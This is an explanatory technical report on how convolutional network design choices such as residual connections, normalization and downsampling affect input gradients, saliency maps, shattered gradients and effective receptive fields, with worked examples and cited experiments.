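# How convolutional network architecture affects gradients, attribution maps and adversarial sensitivity

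## What is an input gradient, and which networks are being compared?

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a list of scores by passing it through a stack of layers, most of which apply small learned filters at every position in the image. In an image classifier, each score belongs to one class, such as "goldfish" or "school bus", and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction. The usual training set is ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

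The input gradient of a convolutional network is the derivative of one class score with respect to every pixel value of the input image. It measures how fast the score would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. Researchers use it to make attribution maps, which score the parts of an image by their importance for the network's output, and attackers use it to find adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that change the output. Two networks can reach about the same accuracy and still have different input gradients. Because the networks usually differ in many design choices at once, working out which choice causes which difference in the gradients takes some care.

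### The layers

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer moves a filter across these grids and at each position computes a weighted sum of the numbers under the filter, plus a constant, the bias. A 3×3 filter on a colour image therefore has 27 weights and one bias. A layer has many filters, and their outputs form its feature map, with one channel per filter. Because a filter keeps the same weights at every position, the layer needs far fewer parameters than one that connects every pixel to every unit. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (Hadji and Wildes, 2018) counts this weight sharing among the main reasons for the success of these networks.

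The stride is how far the filter moves at each step. With suitable padding at the edges, a stride of 1 preserves the height and width of the feature map, and a stride of 2 halves both. The weighted sum is usually followed by a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a non-linearity like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear map.

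Pooling layers have no weights. Max pooling takes the largest number in each small window of a channel, and average pooling takes the mean. A downsampling layer is any layer that shrinks the feature map, either by pooling or by using a stride above one. Downsampling makes each unit in the later layers depend on a larger part of the image.

Batch normalization is a layer that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. For each channel it computes

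y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that channel, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β. During training μ and σ² come from the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others in the batch. Once training is over, fixed averages take their place, and the layer is then only a fixed scale and shift. The subtraction of the mean cancels any bias in the convolution before it, so designers often leave that bias out. The network still has additive constants, because β does the same job.

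The last stage, the classification head, comes in two kinds. A fully connected head has separate weights for each position of the last feature map, so a feature in the top left corner can be weighted differently from the same feature in the centre. A pooled head averages each channel over all positions before applying one linear layer, so every position has equal weight. The first fully connected layer of VGG-16 alone holds about 103 million of the network's 138 million parameters, while the pooled head of ResNet-50 has about 2 million.

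### The architectures

VGG-16 is the plainest of the five networks here. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built it from 13 convolutional layers, all with 3×3 filters at stride 1, and 3 fully connected layers. Five max-pooling layers do all the downsampling. Simonyan and Zisserman chose small filters because a stack of three 3×3 layers covers the same 7×7 area as a single 7×7 layer with fewer weights (27C² instead of 49C² for C channels) and has three ReLUs instead of one. VGG-16 has no normalization layers; they tried an older kind of normalization on their 11-layer network and found no gain.

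InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, dates from the same month, a few months before batch normalization. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a stack of nine modules. Each module applies 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions and a max-pooling branch to the same input and concatenates the results. To save computation, additional 1×1 convolutions reduce the number of channels before the 3×3 and 5×5 filters. Using a pooled head instead of a fully connected one raised accuracy by about 0.6 points.

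*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, along with shallower and deeper versions, all built with residual connections. A residual connection adds a block's input to the output of its layers, so the block computes y = F(x) + x and the layers only have to learn the difference F. ResNet-50 has 16 of these blocks. In each one, F consists of three convolutions (1×1, 3×3, 1×1), each followed by batch normalization, and a ReLU follows the addition. Where the feature map changes shape, a 1×1 convolution on the residual connection gives x the same shape as F(x).

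DenseNet extends the idea of bypasses but concatenates layer outputs instead of adding them. In *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016), each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block and produces a few new channels (32 in the ImageNet versions). Normalization and ReLU come before each convolution, and 2×2 average pooling separates the blocks.

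ConvNeXt is a modernized ResNet. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from ResNet-50 and changed it step by step towards the design of vision Transformers, which use attention instead of convolution. ConvNeXt keeps the residual connections. It first splits the image into 4×4 patches, uses 7×7 filters that each act on a single channel, and has only one non-linearity per block, GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. It also replaces batch normalization with layer normalization, which computes its mean and variance from each image even after training and so, unlike batch normalization, never becomes a fixed scale and shift.

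| Network | Layers with weights | Residual connections | Normalization | Downsampling | Head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 16 | no | none | five 2×2 max pools | fully connected |
| InceptionV1 | 22 | no; parallel branches, concatenated | no batch normalization | 7×7 convolution at stride 2, four 3×3 max pools | pooled |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | yes, 16 blocks | batch | 7×7 convolution at stride 2, one 3×3 max pool, three stages that open with stride 2 | pooled |
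| DenseNet-121 | 121 | no; concatenation instead of addition | batch | 7×7 convolution at stride 2, one 3×3 max pool, three 2×2 average pools | pooled |
| ConvNeXt-T | 59 | yes, 18 blocks | layer | 4×4 convolution at stride 4, three 2×2 convolutions at stride 2 | pooled |

All five networks reduce a 224×224 image to a 7×7 feature map before the head. Their accuracies are fairly close, although their designs differ considerably. He and colleagues found that the correct class was missing from the top five predictions for 9.33% of images with VGG-16, 9.15% with InceptionV1 and 6.71% with ResNet-50.

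VGG-16 and ResNet-50 differ in every column of the table, so a difference between their gradients does not by itself show that residual connections caused it. Kaiming He and colleagues tested the effect of residual connections on accuracy in a controlled comparison. They built a 34-layer plain network with batch normalization, strided convolutions and a pooled head, then added residual connections and changed nothing else. The share of images whose top prediction was wrong fell from 28.54% to 25.03%. VGG-16 scored 28.07% on the same test, so a plain network with most of ResNet's other features did no better than VGG-16.

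Differences in training can also confound comparisons between architectures. Liu and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% with a longer, more modern training procedure and no change to the architecture, so two networks called "ResNet-50" may not be equivalent.

### The input gradient, by the chain rule

Let S be the score of one class before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses scores rather than probabilities because a class's probability can rise when the other classes' scores fall, even if its own score stays the same.

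Each layer has a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. If the network has L layers, the chain rule gives the input gradient as the product

∂S/∂x = J_L · J_(L−1) · … · J_2 · J_1.

J_L has a single row because S is a single number. Backpropagation evaluates the product from the left, one layer at a time, so one backward pass gives the derivatives for all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image.

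The Jacobian of a convolution consists of the filter weights and is the same for every image. For a ReLU, it is a diagonal matrix with 1 where the unit's input is positive and 0 elsewhere. Max pooling passes the derivative back only to the largest input in each window, while average pooling splits it equally among the inputs. After training, batch normalization multiplies each channel by a constant. So in VGG-16 or ResNet-50, the image affects its gradient only through which ReLUs are on and which inputs max pooling selects. Biases do not appear in the product of Jacobians, but they affect which ReLUs are on.

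A network with two pixels and three hidden units is enough to show this. Let

u₁ = x₁ − x₂
u₂ = −x₁ + x₂
u₃ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1
S = ReLU(u₁) + 5·ReLU(u₂) + ReLU(u₃).

For the image x = (2, 1) the hidden values are 1, −1 and 3. The second unit is off, and S = 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. The Jacobian of the output layer is the row (1, 5, 1). The Jacobian of the ReLU has 1, 0, 1 on its diagonal and turns that row into (1, 0, 1). The Jacobian of the first layer has the rows (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 2), so the input gradient is

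1·(1, −1) + 0·(−1, 1) + 1·(1, 2) = (2, 1).

If the image moves to (1.4, 1.6), the first unit switches off, the second switches on, and the gradient becomes 5·(−1, 1) + (1, 2) = (−4, 7). The old gradient predicts that this move lowers the score by 0.6, but the score rises by 0.6, to 4.6. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches, and a deep network has many units that can switch.

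### From the gradient to an attribution map

A saliency map shows the size of the input gradient at each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value and, for colour images, the largest value across the three channels.

Input times gradient multiplies each pixel value by its derivative. In the example at (2, 1), the products are (4, 1). They sum to 5 rather than the score of 4 because they leave out the third unit's bias of −1.

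Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image x′ to the actual image and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

The baseline is often a black image. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps along the line approximate the integral to within 5%. The attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′). *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states this identity for differentiable networks, and it also holds in the example. The third unit is off for the first quarter of the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the average gradient is (1.75, 0.5), and the attributions are (3.5, 0.5), which sum to 4.

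SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. The name comes from *SmoothGrad* (2017), by Smilkov and colleagues. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that a noise level of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave sharper maps.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the final convolutional layer, before it reaches the input. It uses the gradient of the class score at that layer to produce a coarse map of the important regions (*Grad-CAM*, 2016), so the map depends on what that layer is in each architecture.

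Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and redistributes it backward layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs roughly in proportion to what they contributed. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) notes that Integrated Gradients, unlike LRP, is guaranteed to give identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. This matters when comparing architectures, because two networks with identical outputs can have different LRP maps if they are wired differently.

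### Training, appearance and correctness

"Residual connections improve gradient flow" is a claim about training. It refers to the gradient of the training error with respect to the weights, which may become too small to be useful by the time it reaches the early layers. Even for training, the claim needs care. In their plain networks, which lack residual connections, He and colleagues found that batch normalization kept gradients at a healthy size, yet the 34-layer network still ended with a higher training error than the 18-layer one. Training for three times as many steps did not fix this. They judged vanishing gradients an unlikely cause and guessed that the deeper network was converging very slowly.

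After training, the weights are fixed, and the input gradient is the derivative of a class score with respect to the pixels. A gradient of ordinary size can still vary like white noise from pixel to pixel and from image to image, which is the idea behind the term "shattered gradients". So we can't infer from a ResNet's ease of training that its saliency maps will be clean, and we have to inspect the maps themselves.

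A clean map can also be incorrect. A map is correct to the extent that it matches what the network uses, which can be tested by changing the image and watching the output. The input gradient is always right about infinitely small changes, but it can be badly wrong about modest ones, as the two-pixel network showed. A map that highlights the object a person would pick out may still be incorrect, since the network may be relying on the background. When Simonyan and colleagues entered saliency maps in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, their error was 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%. That was respectable for a network that was not trained on object locations, but it measures how well the maps find objects rather than how well they match what the network uses.

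Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) measured tidiness and correctness separately in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T on 80-class subsets of ImageNet and scored Grad-CAM maps at ten stages of training. (Their "Faithfulness" is correctness as used here, while their "Correctness" tests whether a map changes when the weights are randomized.) As VGG-16 grew more accurate, its maps became much sparser and simpler. The correlation between a map's scores and the effect of removing the corresponding parts of the image showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three networks.

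## How do residual connections change the gradient?

In a plain network, the input gradient is a product of Jacobians, one per layer, and long products tend to shrink towards zero or blow up. Over 30 layers, halving the gradient at each layer leaves about a billionth of it at the pixels, while multiplying it by 1.5 at each layer makes it about 190,000 times larger. These are the vanishing and exploding gradient problems, and residual connections are usually described as a way to keep gradients from vanishing.

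The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates an extreme case of the effect with a stack of 30 fully connected layers, each followed by a sigmoid, an S-shaped non-linearity whose slope never exceeds 0.25. The gradient at the first layer is about 2×10⁻¹⁹ times that at the last. With residual connections, where each layer adds 0.3 times its sigmoid output to its input, the ratio is 1.05.

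This overstates the benefit of residual connections, because the plain networks in this report do not use sigmoids. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when its input is positive, and in layers of N units, random initial weights with variance 2/N preserve the average size of the gradient through a stack of ReLU layers. In 2015, He and colleagues considered the vanishing gradient problem largely solved by careful initialization and normalization layers, so the benefit of residual connections must come from something else as well.

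### The identity term

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what a residual connection does to the backward pass. Suppose each block computes

x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l).

Repeated substitution gives, for any later block L,

x_L = x_l + F_l(x_l) + F_(l+1)(x_(l+1)) + … + F_(L−1)(x_(L−1)),

so a late feature map is an early one plus a sum of corrections. For the training error E, the chain rule then gives

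∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L · (I + ∂/∂x_l [F_l(x_l) + … + F_(L−1)(x_(L−1))]).

The identity matrix I carries the gradient from block L back to block l without passing it through any weights. The gradient could still vanish if the term added to I were exactly −I, but He and colleagues thought this was unlikely to happen for every image in a batch.

The same algebra applies to a class score S. If J_l is the Jacobian of F_l, each block has the Jacobian I + J_l, and a network with n blocks has the input gradient

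∂S/∂x = J_head · (I + J_n) ⋯ (I + J_2)(I + J_1) · J_stem.

The stem consists of the layers before the first block. In ResNet-50, no residual connection bypasses the stem, so even the most direct path from the class score to the pixels goes through some ordinary layers.

The identity term makes it hard for the gradient to vanish, but it does not stop it from growing. If every J_l mapped the gradient to 0.2 times itself, each block would multiply the gradient by 1.2, and 54 blocks would multiply it by 1.2⁵⁴, or nearly 19,000. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) derives conditions under which residual connections slow this growth. One condition is that the gradients through the connection and through the bypassed layers are uncorrelated. This is not guaranteed in a real network, because the forward and backward passes share weights.

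To see how much the identity matters, He and colleagues altered the residual connections in a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks. They trained each version on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. The original network had a test error of 6.61%. Multiplying x by 0.5 on every connection scales the direct term by 0.5⁵⁴, about 6×10⁻¹⁷, and the network failed to train properly. Halving F as well brought the test error to 12.35%. Putting a learned 1×1 convolution on every connection gave a test error of 12.22% and also raised the training error, even though such a convolution can represent the identity and so the network loses no expressive power.

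Actual ResNets only approximate the formula. In ResNet-50, a ReLU follows each addition, so the Jacobian of a block is D_l(I + J_l), where D_l is the Jacobian of that ReLU. The direct route therefore passes through 16 ReLUs. These seem to do little harm at ordinary depths. The input to a block is already non-negative, so the sum falls below zero only where F is strongly negative, and He and colleagues observed that this becomes less frequent with training. The ReLUs did matter at 1,001 layers. Moving batch normalization and ReLU in front of the convolutions, called pre-activation, leaves nothing on the residual connection after the addition, and this cut the CIFAR-10 error from 7.61% to 4.92%.

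The shortcut is also not an identity connection in the first block of each of ResNet-50's four stages, where it is a 1×1 convolution. The longest run of identity connections is therefore only five blocks.

### Eight paths through three blocks

Multiplying out the Jacobians of three blocks gives

(I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₃ + J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂ + J₃J₂J₁.

Each of the eight terms corresponds to a path that takes either the layers or the bypass at every block, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. A plain network would have only the last term. If each J were the number 0.2, the plain gradient would be 0.008 and the residual gradient would be 1 + 0.6 + 0.12 + 0.008 = 1.728, nearly all of it from paths that go through the layers of at most one block.

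*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) introduced this view and proposed that the paths of a ResNet behave much like the members of an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. The expansion above is exact for the gradient (apart from the ReLU after the addition), but the eight paths are not separate networks, because which ReLUs are on in the third block depends on what the first two blocks added. Veit and colleagues tested how far the paths depend on each other by damaging trained networks.

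Veit et al. (2016) removed single blocks from a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, leaving only the residual connection. The error barely changed, except for modest jumps at the downsampling blocks. They also trained a 15-layer VGG-style network with 128 channels in every layer, so that they could remove any layer without a shape mismatch. Removing any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. When they deleted several blocks from the ResNet, its error rose smoothly as they deleted more. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, about one path in a thousand remains, and the error was around 20%. Shuffling the order of the blocks also degraded performance gradually.

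The contrast with VGG can be explained without treating the ResNet as an ensemble. Kaiming He and colleagues had found in 2015 that the functions F in trained ResNets generally have small outputs, so removing one block leaves the next with roughly the input it was trained on. A layer in a plain network replaces its input entirely, so removing it gives the next layer channels with different meanings. One layer is also a much larger share of the 15-layer VGG network than one block is of the 54-block ResNet.

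*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) also gives the ensemble view some support. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network with ten parallel residual functions in each block had an error of 6.42%, compared with 6.37% for a 110-layer pre-activation ResNet with the same number of parameters. Very long paths are apparently not needed for this accuracy, but the comparison does not show how the 110-layer network reaches it.

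Veit and colleagues then measured which paths carry the gradient. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, so in a network with 54 blocks the average path goes through 27, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35. In the trained network, they sent gradients backward along randomly chosen single paths, each passing through the layers of k blocks and along the residual connection everywhere else. They took 1,000 measurements for each k. The size of the gradient at the input fell roughly exponentially with k. They multiplied this size by the number of paths of each length and found that almost all of the gradient comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

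The multiplication assumes that gradients from different paths add up instead of partly cancelling. If they were uncorrelated, their sum would grow only with the square root of the number of paths, and long paths would count for even less. The conclusion that short paths dominate is therefore safer than the exact range. Veit and colleagues also trained a network that used only 23 of the 54 blocks for each batch, which shortened the average path to 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant.

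The balance between short and long paths can change during training. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) attributes this mostly to γ, the learned scale in batch normalization, which can increase or reduce a block's contribution. Blocks also receive different amounts of gradient. For ResNet-50, *CascadeFormer* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between a block's share of the gradient during training and its importance to the trained network.

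*The Effective Depth Paradox* (Fischer and Pitts, 2026) also uses path length to compare architectures, averaging the shortest and longest paths. By this measure, a two-layer residual block counts as one layer, and an Inception module whose branches have one or two layers counts as 1.5. Fischer and Pitts trained eight VGG, ResNet and InceptionV1 networks on CIFAR-10, all with batch normalization and the same training procedure. As depth increased, the VGG networks' accuracy levelled off early, while the ResNets' kept improving. But accuracy correlated almost equally well with ordinary depth (0.94) and average path length (0.93), and Fischer and Pitts acknowledge that eight networks from three families are too few to separate the two.

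*Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) uses the decomposition to speed up training by computing the gradient along the residual connections first. Attackers can also use it by giving these connections extra weight when they compute adversarial perturbations.

### Shattered gradients

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) examines how similar the gradients for different inputs are. If they point in unrelated directions, averaging them over a batch cancels most of the gradient and makes training less effective.

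Their basic experiment uses networks that take one number as input and return one number, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and random weights. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With a single hidden layer, the derivative is a sum of the weights of the units that are on. Units switch on one after another along the grid, and each adds its own random weight, so the derivative follows a random walk. Its graph resembles brown noise, in which neighbouring points have similar values. In a plain network with 24 layers, the graph looked like white noise, and the derivative at one point did not help predict the derivative at the next. The graph for a 50-layer residual network with batch normalization and scaled-down blocks was between these two.

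The derivative jumps because ReLUs switch on and off, as in the two-pixel network of the previous section.

To prove theorems about this, Balduzzi and colleagues assumed "typical datapoints", meaning that each input turns on half of the units in every layer, and any two inputs have a quarter of the units on in common. This is what would happen if each unit were on with probability one half, independently for each input. They found that the assumption holds on average in random networks with batch normalization. Without batch normalization, units respond more and more alike to different inputs as depth increases. By layer 50 of a plain network, each unit was either on for every input, which makes it effectively linear, or off for every input.

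The proof counts paths again, this time through individual units. The gradient at a unit is a sum over all paths from it to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on. Since the weights are random and independent, contributions from different paths are uncorrelated. The covariance between the gradients for two inputs therefore depends only on how many paths are open for both. With N units per layer and L layers, one input opens (N/2)^L paths, and two inputs share (N/4)^L. Each path has variance (2/N)^L. So the gradient has

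variance (N/2)^L · (2/N)^L = 1
covariance (N/4)^L · (2/N)^L = 1/2^L.

The gradient's variance does not depend on depth, so the gradient neither vanishes nor explodes, but the correlation still halves with every layer.

In a residual network, the bypass is open for both inputs at every layer, so each layer multiplies the gradient's variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + ½. After L layers, the variance is 2^L and the correlation is (3/2)^L / 2^L = (3/4)^L. For L = 20, the correlation is about 0.000001 in the plain network and 0.003 in the residual one, which is more than 3,000 times larger but still close to zero. The variance of the residual gradient has grown by a factor of about a million.

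With batch normalization, every block adds a similar amount of variance to the running sum, so the sum's variance grows steadily with depth. The batch normalization inside each later block divides by this growing spread, which shrinks the block's effect on the gradient. The l-th layer multiplies the covariance by about 1 + 1/(2l), instead of 1 + ½ without batch normalization. Balduzzi and colleagues also included a factor β that scales down the output of each block. With both batch normalization and this scaling, the correlation falls only as about 1/(β√L).

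| Random network | Variance of the gradient | Correlation between two inputs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1 | 1/2^L | 0.000001 at L = 20 |
| Residual, no normalization | 2^L | (3/4)^L | 0.003 at L = 20 |
| Residual, batch normalization, blocks scaled by β | β²(L − 1) + 1 | about 1/(β√L) | 0.7 at L = 100 with β = 0.1; 0.1 with β = 1 |

The last formula is asymptotic and is inaccurate when β√L is small. At L = 100 and β = 0.1, it gives a correlation of 1, whereas the full calculation gives about 0.7 (a covariance of about 1.41 divided by a variance of 1.99). Standard ResNets have no fixed β, but the learned scale γ in a block's last batch normalization can have the same effect.

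Residual connections alone slow the decay but leave it exponential. Making the decay gentle also requires batch normalization. In a plain network, batch normalization makes the decay steeper because the units switch on and off more independently. VGG-16 has no normalization layers, so the typical-datapoints assumption may not apply to it at all.

Scaling the blocks down further can stop the decay. If the weight of each block shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, and the weight on the bypass increases to compensate, the correlation settles at 1/√e, about 0.61, however deep the network is. But each block then contributes less as the network gets deeper. Gradients shatter less in a residual network because the network is closer to linear.

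### The tests on images

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with plain and residual convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers. The two kinds of network had equivalent sizes and both used batch normalization, so this is a much cleaner test of residual connections than comparing VGG with ResNet. For batches of 256 images, they collected the input gradients in a matrix and divided its effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the gradients take, by that of a matrix of pure noise. This ratio rose much faster with depth in the plain networks than in the residual ones. The average gradient over a batch also shrank faster in the plain networks relative to the gradients' spread, as it should if the gradients for different images cancel.

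They then tried to remove shattering without adding residual connections. Their "looks linear" initialization replaces each ReLU with a pair, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and gives the two halves opposite weights:

W·ReLU(x) − W·ReLU(−x) = Wx.

The whole network therefore starts out linear, with the same gradient for every input. It becomes non-linear as training changes the two sets of weights separately. Balduzzi and colleagues trained networks of up to 198 layers on CIFAR-10. At that depth, the ordinary plain network did worse than a linear classifier, which reached 40% accuracy. The plain network with the new initialization performed about as well as a ResNet.

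This is good evidence that shattering is an obstacle to training, because a plain network with the same paired ReLUs but ordinary initialization got steadily worse with depth. However, the new initialization also used orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of a signal, and these may account for some of the gain.

*Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) offers a rival explanation. It attributes much of the difficulty of training deep networks to singularities, regions where some weights are redundant, so changing them doesn't affect the output. Residual connections break up these regions. The paper reports that skip connections made of dense orthogonal matrices perform better than identity ones, even though both prevent vanishing gradients. It also treats shattering as a separate problem, since linear networks can have vanishing gradients and singularities but never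 shattered gradients. More than one of these explanations could be right.

### Do trained networks still have shattered gradients?

The theorems describe fully connected networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training but left the question open. Saliency maps come from trained networks, so how well the theorems apply to them depends partly on the answer.

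The formulas may not hold after training, because the proof assumes that the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated. *Residual Alignment* (2024) examined the Jacobians J_l of the blocks in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. The directions that each Jacobian stretches most lined up from block to block, but not before training or in trained networks without residual connections. The blocks of a trained ResNet therefore act on the gradient in a coordinated way that the random model leaves out.

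*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured how similar the leading directions of the weight gradients are in adjacent layers. With residual connections, the similarity was 0.95 at the first backward pass. Without them, it was 0.05 to 0.07 at the end of training, no better than chance. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) measured the coupling between layers in small fully connected networks. In an untrained plain network with 12 layers, the coupling fell from 1 to 0.24 as the distance between layers grew, while residual networks largely preserved it. Training narrowed the gap by raising the coupling in plain networks and lowering it in residual ones.

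All three studies compare layers, not inputs, so they don't measure shattering, or how strongly the gradients for two images correlate after training. They do make it plausible that residual connections still affect the gradients of a trained network, but since the gap narrows, we can't assume that a difference at initialization keeps its size.

### What carries over to saliency maps

The decomposition into identity and Jacobian terms follows from the chain rule, so it holds for any weights. A ResNet's saliency map is a sum over paths, and the identity terms carry any pattern in a later layer's gradient back to earlier layers, including the grid patterns that downsampling produces.

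Shattering is relevant to how stable an attribution map is when the image changes slightly. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that in ReLU networks tiny perturbations can change the gradient sharply, even when the image looks the same and the network assigns it the same class. *SmoothGrad* uses averaging to remedy this. If the differences at initialization survive training, a deep plain network with batch normalization should give less stable maps than a ResNet of the same depth. This can be tested, but the CIFAR-10 experiment by Balduzzi and colleagues does not settle it because it checked theorems about untrained networks.

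The theorems on shattered gradients do not prove that shattering makes one network's saliency map grainier than another's. They compare the gradient at the same unit for two inputs, whereas speckle in a saliency map is a lack of correlation between neighbouring pixels for one input. In the random plain network of the proof, paths that start from two different pixels are always different, so the gradients at those pixels are uncorrelated at every depth, with or without shattering. The fully connected model also has no notion of neighbouring pixels.

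It is also unclear whether a noisy map is faulty. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three earlier hypotheses. The noise may accurately reflect what the network does, it may come from the discontinuous gradients of ReLU and max pooling, or the map may miss important features because their derivatives are small. Shattering fits the second hypothesis. If the first is right, a cleaner map from a ResNet would mean that the ResNet computes something different.

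### The effective receptive field

Residual connections also affect how far the gradient spreads across the image. A unit's receptive field is the area of the image that can influence it. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) studied the part of this area that has a non-negligible influence, which they called the effective receptive field. They measured each pixel's influence by the derivative of the unit with respect to that pixel, which is the input gradient of a single unit rather than of a class score.

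A pixel at the centre of the receptive field can reach the unit by many routes through the filters, and a pixel at the edge by very few. In a stack of n convolutions with equal weights, the number of routes follows a bell curve. For k×k filters at stride 1, its standard deviation is

√(n(k² − 1)/12).

Twenty layers of 3×3 filters have a receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the influence along a row has a standard deviation of only 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of it falls within the central 15 pixels. Four times as many layers would make the receptive field about four times as wide, but the effective receptive field only twice as wide. Luo and colleagues obtained the same shape for the variance of the gradient in networks with random weights, and nearly the same shape with ReLUs. In their simulations, the effective size grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the predicted square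 root.

Their analysis also showed that residual connections make the effective receptive field smaller. Intuitively, a path in the expansion that bypasses a convolution doesn't spread at that layer, so short paths stay close to the centre. If the bypass and the convolution had equal weight at each of the 20 layers, the field's standard deviation would fall from 3.7 to 2.6 pixels.

Training enlarges the effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet with 17 blocks and no downsampling on CIFAR-10. Its theoretical receptive field was 74 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the images. The effective field grew considerably during training but still did not fill the image. In a second ResNet, trained to label the parts of street scenes, the effective field's diameter grew from 100 to about 150 pixels, compared with a theoretical 505. They did not train matching plain networks,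 so the claim that residual connections shrink the effective field rests on the analysis of untrained networks.

A saliency map can cover much of the image even when the effective receptive field is small. The pooled head of ResNet-50 averages over 49 positions, and the map for a class score adds up the gradients from all of them. The effective field determines how local each position's contribution is, and its size depends heavily on downsampling. When Luo and colleagues gave 3 layers of a 15-layer network a stride of 2, the effective field grew significantly. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured the field in ResNet-50 over 5,000 photographs and found that it grew from one stage to the next by roughly the ratio of their strides, a factor of two.

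## Why do saliency maps show grids and speckle?

In a raw saliency map of an ImageNet classifier, bright and dark pixels alternate so densely that the object in the photograph is often hard to make out. Some of this texture forms a regular grid, or checkerboard, and the rest is irregular speckle. The grid comes from downsampling layers, which pass more gradient back to some positions than to their neighbours. Downsampling also explains part of the speckle, but probably not most of it.

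### The backward pass of each downsampling layer

A layer that halves the height and width of a feature map has four input positions for every output position. In the backward pass, it distributes one gradient value over those four positions, and how it does this depends on the type of downsampling layer.

Average pooling splits each output's gradient equally among the inputs in its window, while max pooling sends all of it to the largest input. The position of the largest input depends on the image, so max pooling produces an only roughly regular pattern, and a slight change to the image can move the gradient to a neighbouring position. In VGG-16, the 3×3 convolutions between the five max-pooling layers spread the gradient out again. Without any layers between the pools, each of the 49 positions in the final feature map would send its gradient to a single pixel. ResNet-50 has one max-pooling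 layer, with overlapping 3×3 windows at stride 2, so one large value can be the maximum of up to four windows and receive the gradient from all of them.

In a strided convolution, an input position receives a contribution from every window that covers it. With a 3×3 filter at stride 2, the windows are centred on every second row and column. Along one row, a position at the centre of a window lies under that window only, while the position next to it lies under the edges of two. In two dimensions, a position therefore lies under one, two or four windows. If all weights and all incoming gradients are 1, the result away from the borders is

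```
1  2  1  2
2  4  2  4
1  2  1  2
2  4  2  4
```

The number of filter positions that cover each pixel varies in a grid pattern, which is the same for every image. Larger filters make this pattern weaker. In the first layer of ResNet-50, which uses 7×7 filters at stride 2, each pixel away from the image border is covered by 9, 12 or 16 filter positions.

A filter as wide as its stride covers every input position once, but it can still produce a grid in the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2×2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. At stride 2, the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one position in each 2×2 block and 1 at the other three. ConvNeXt's downsampling layers all use filters as wide as their stride.

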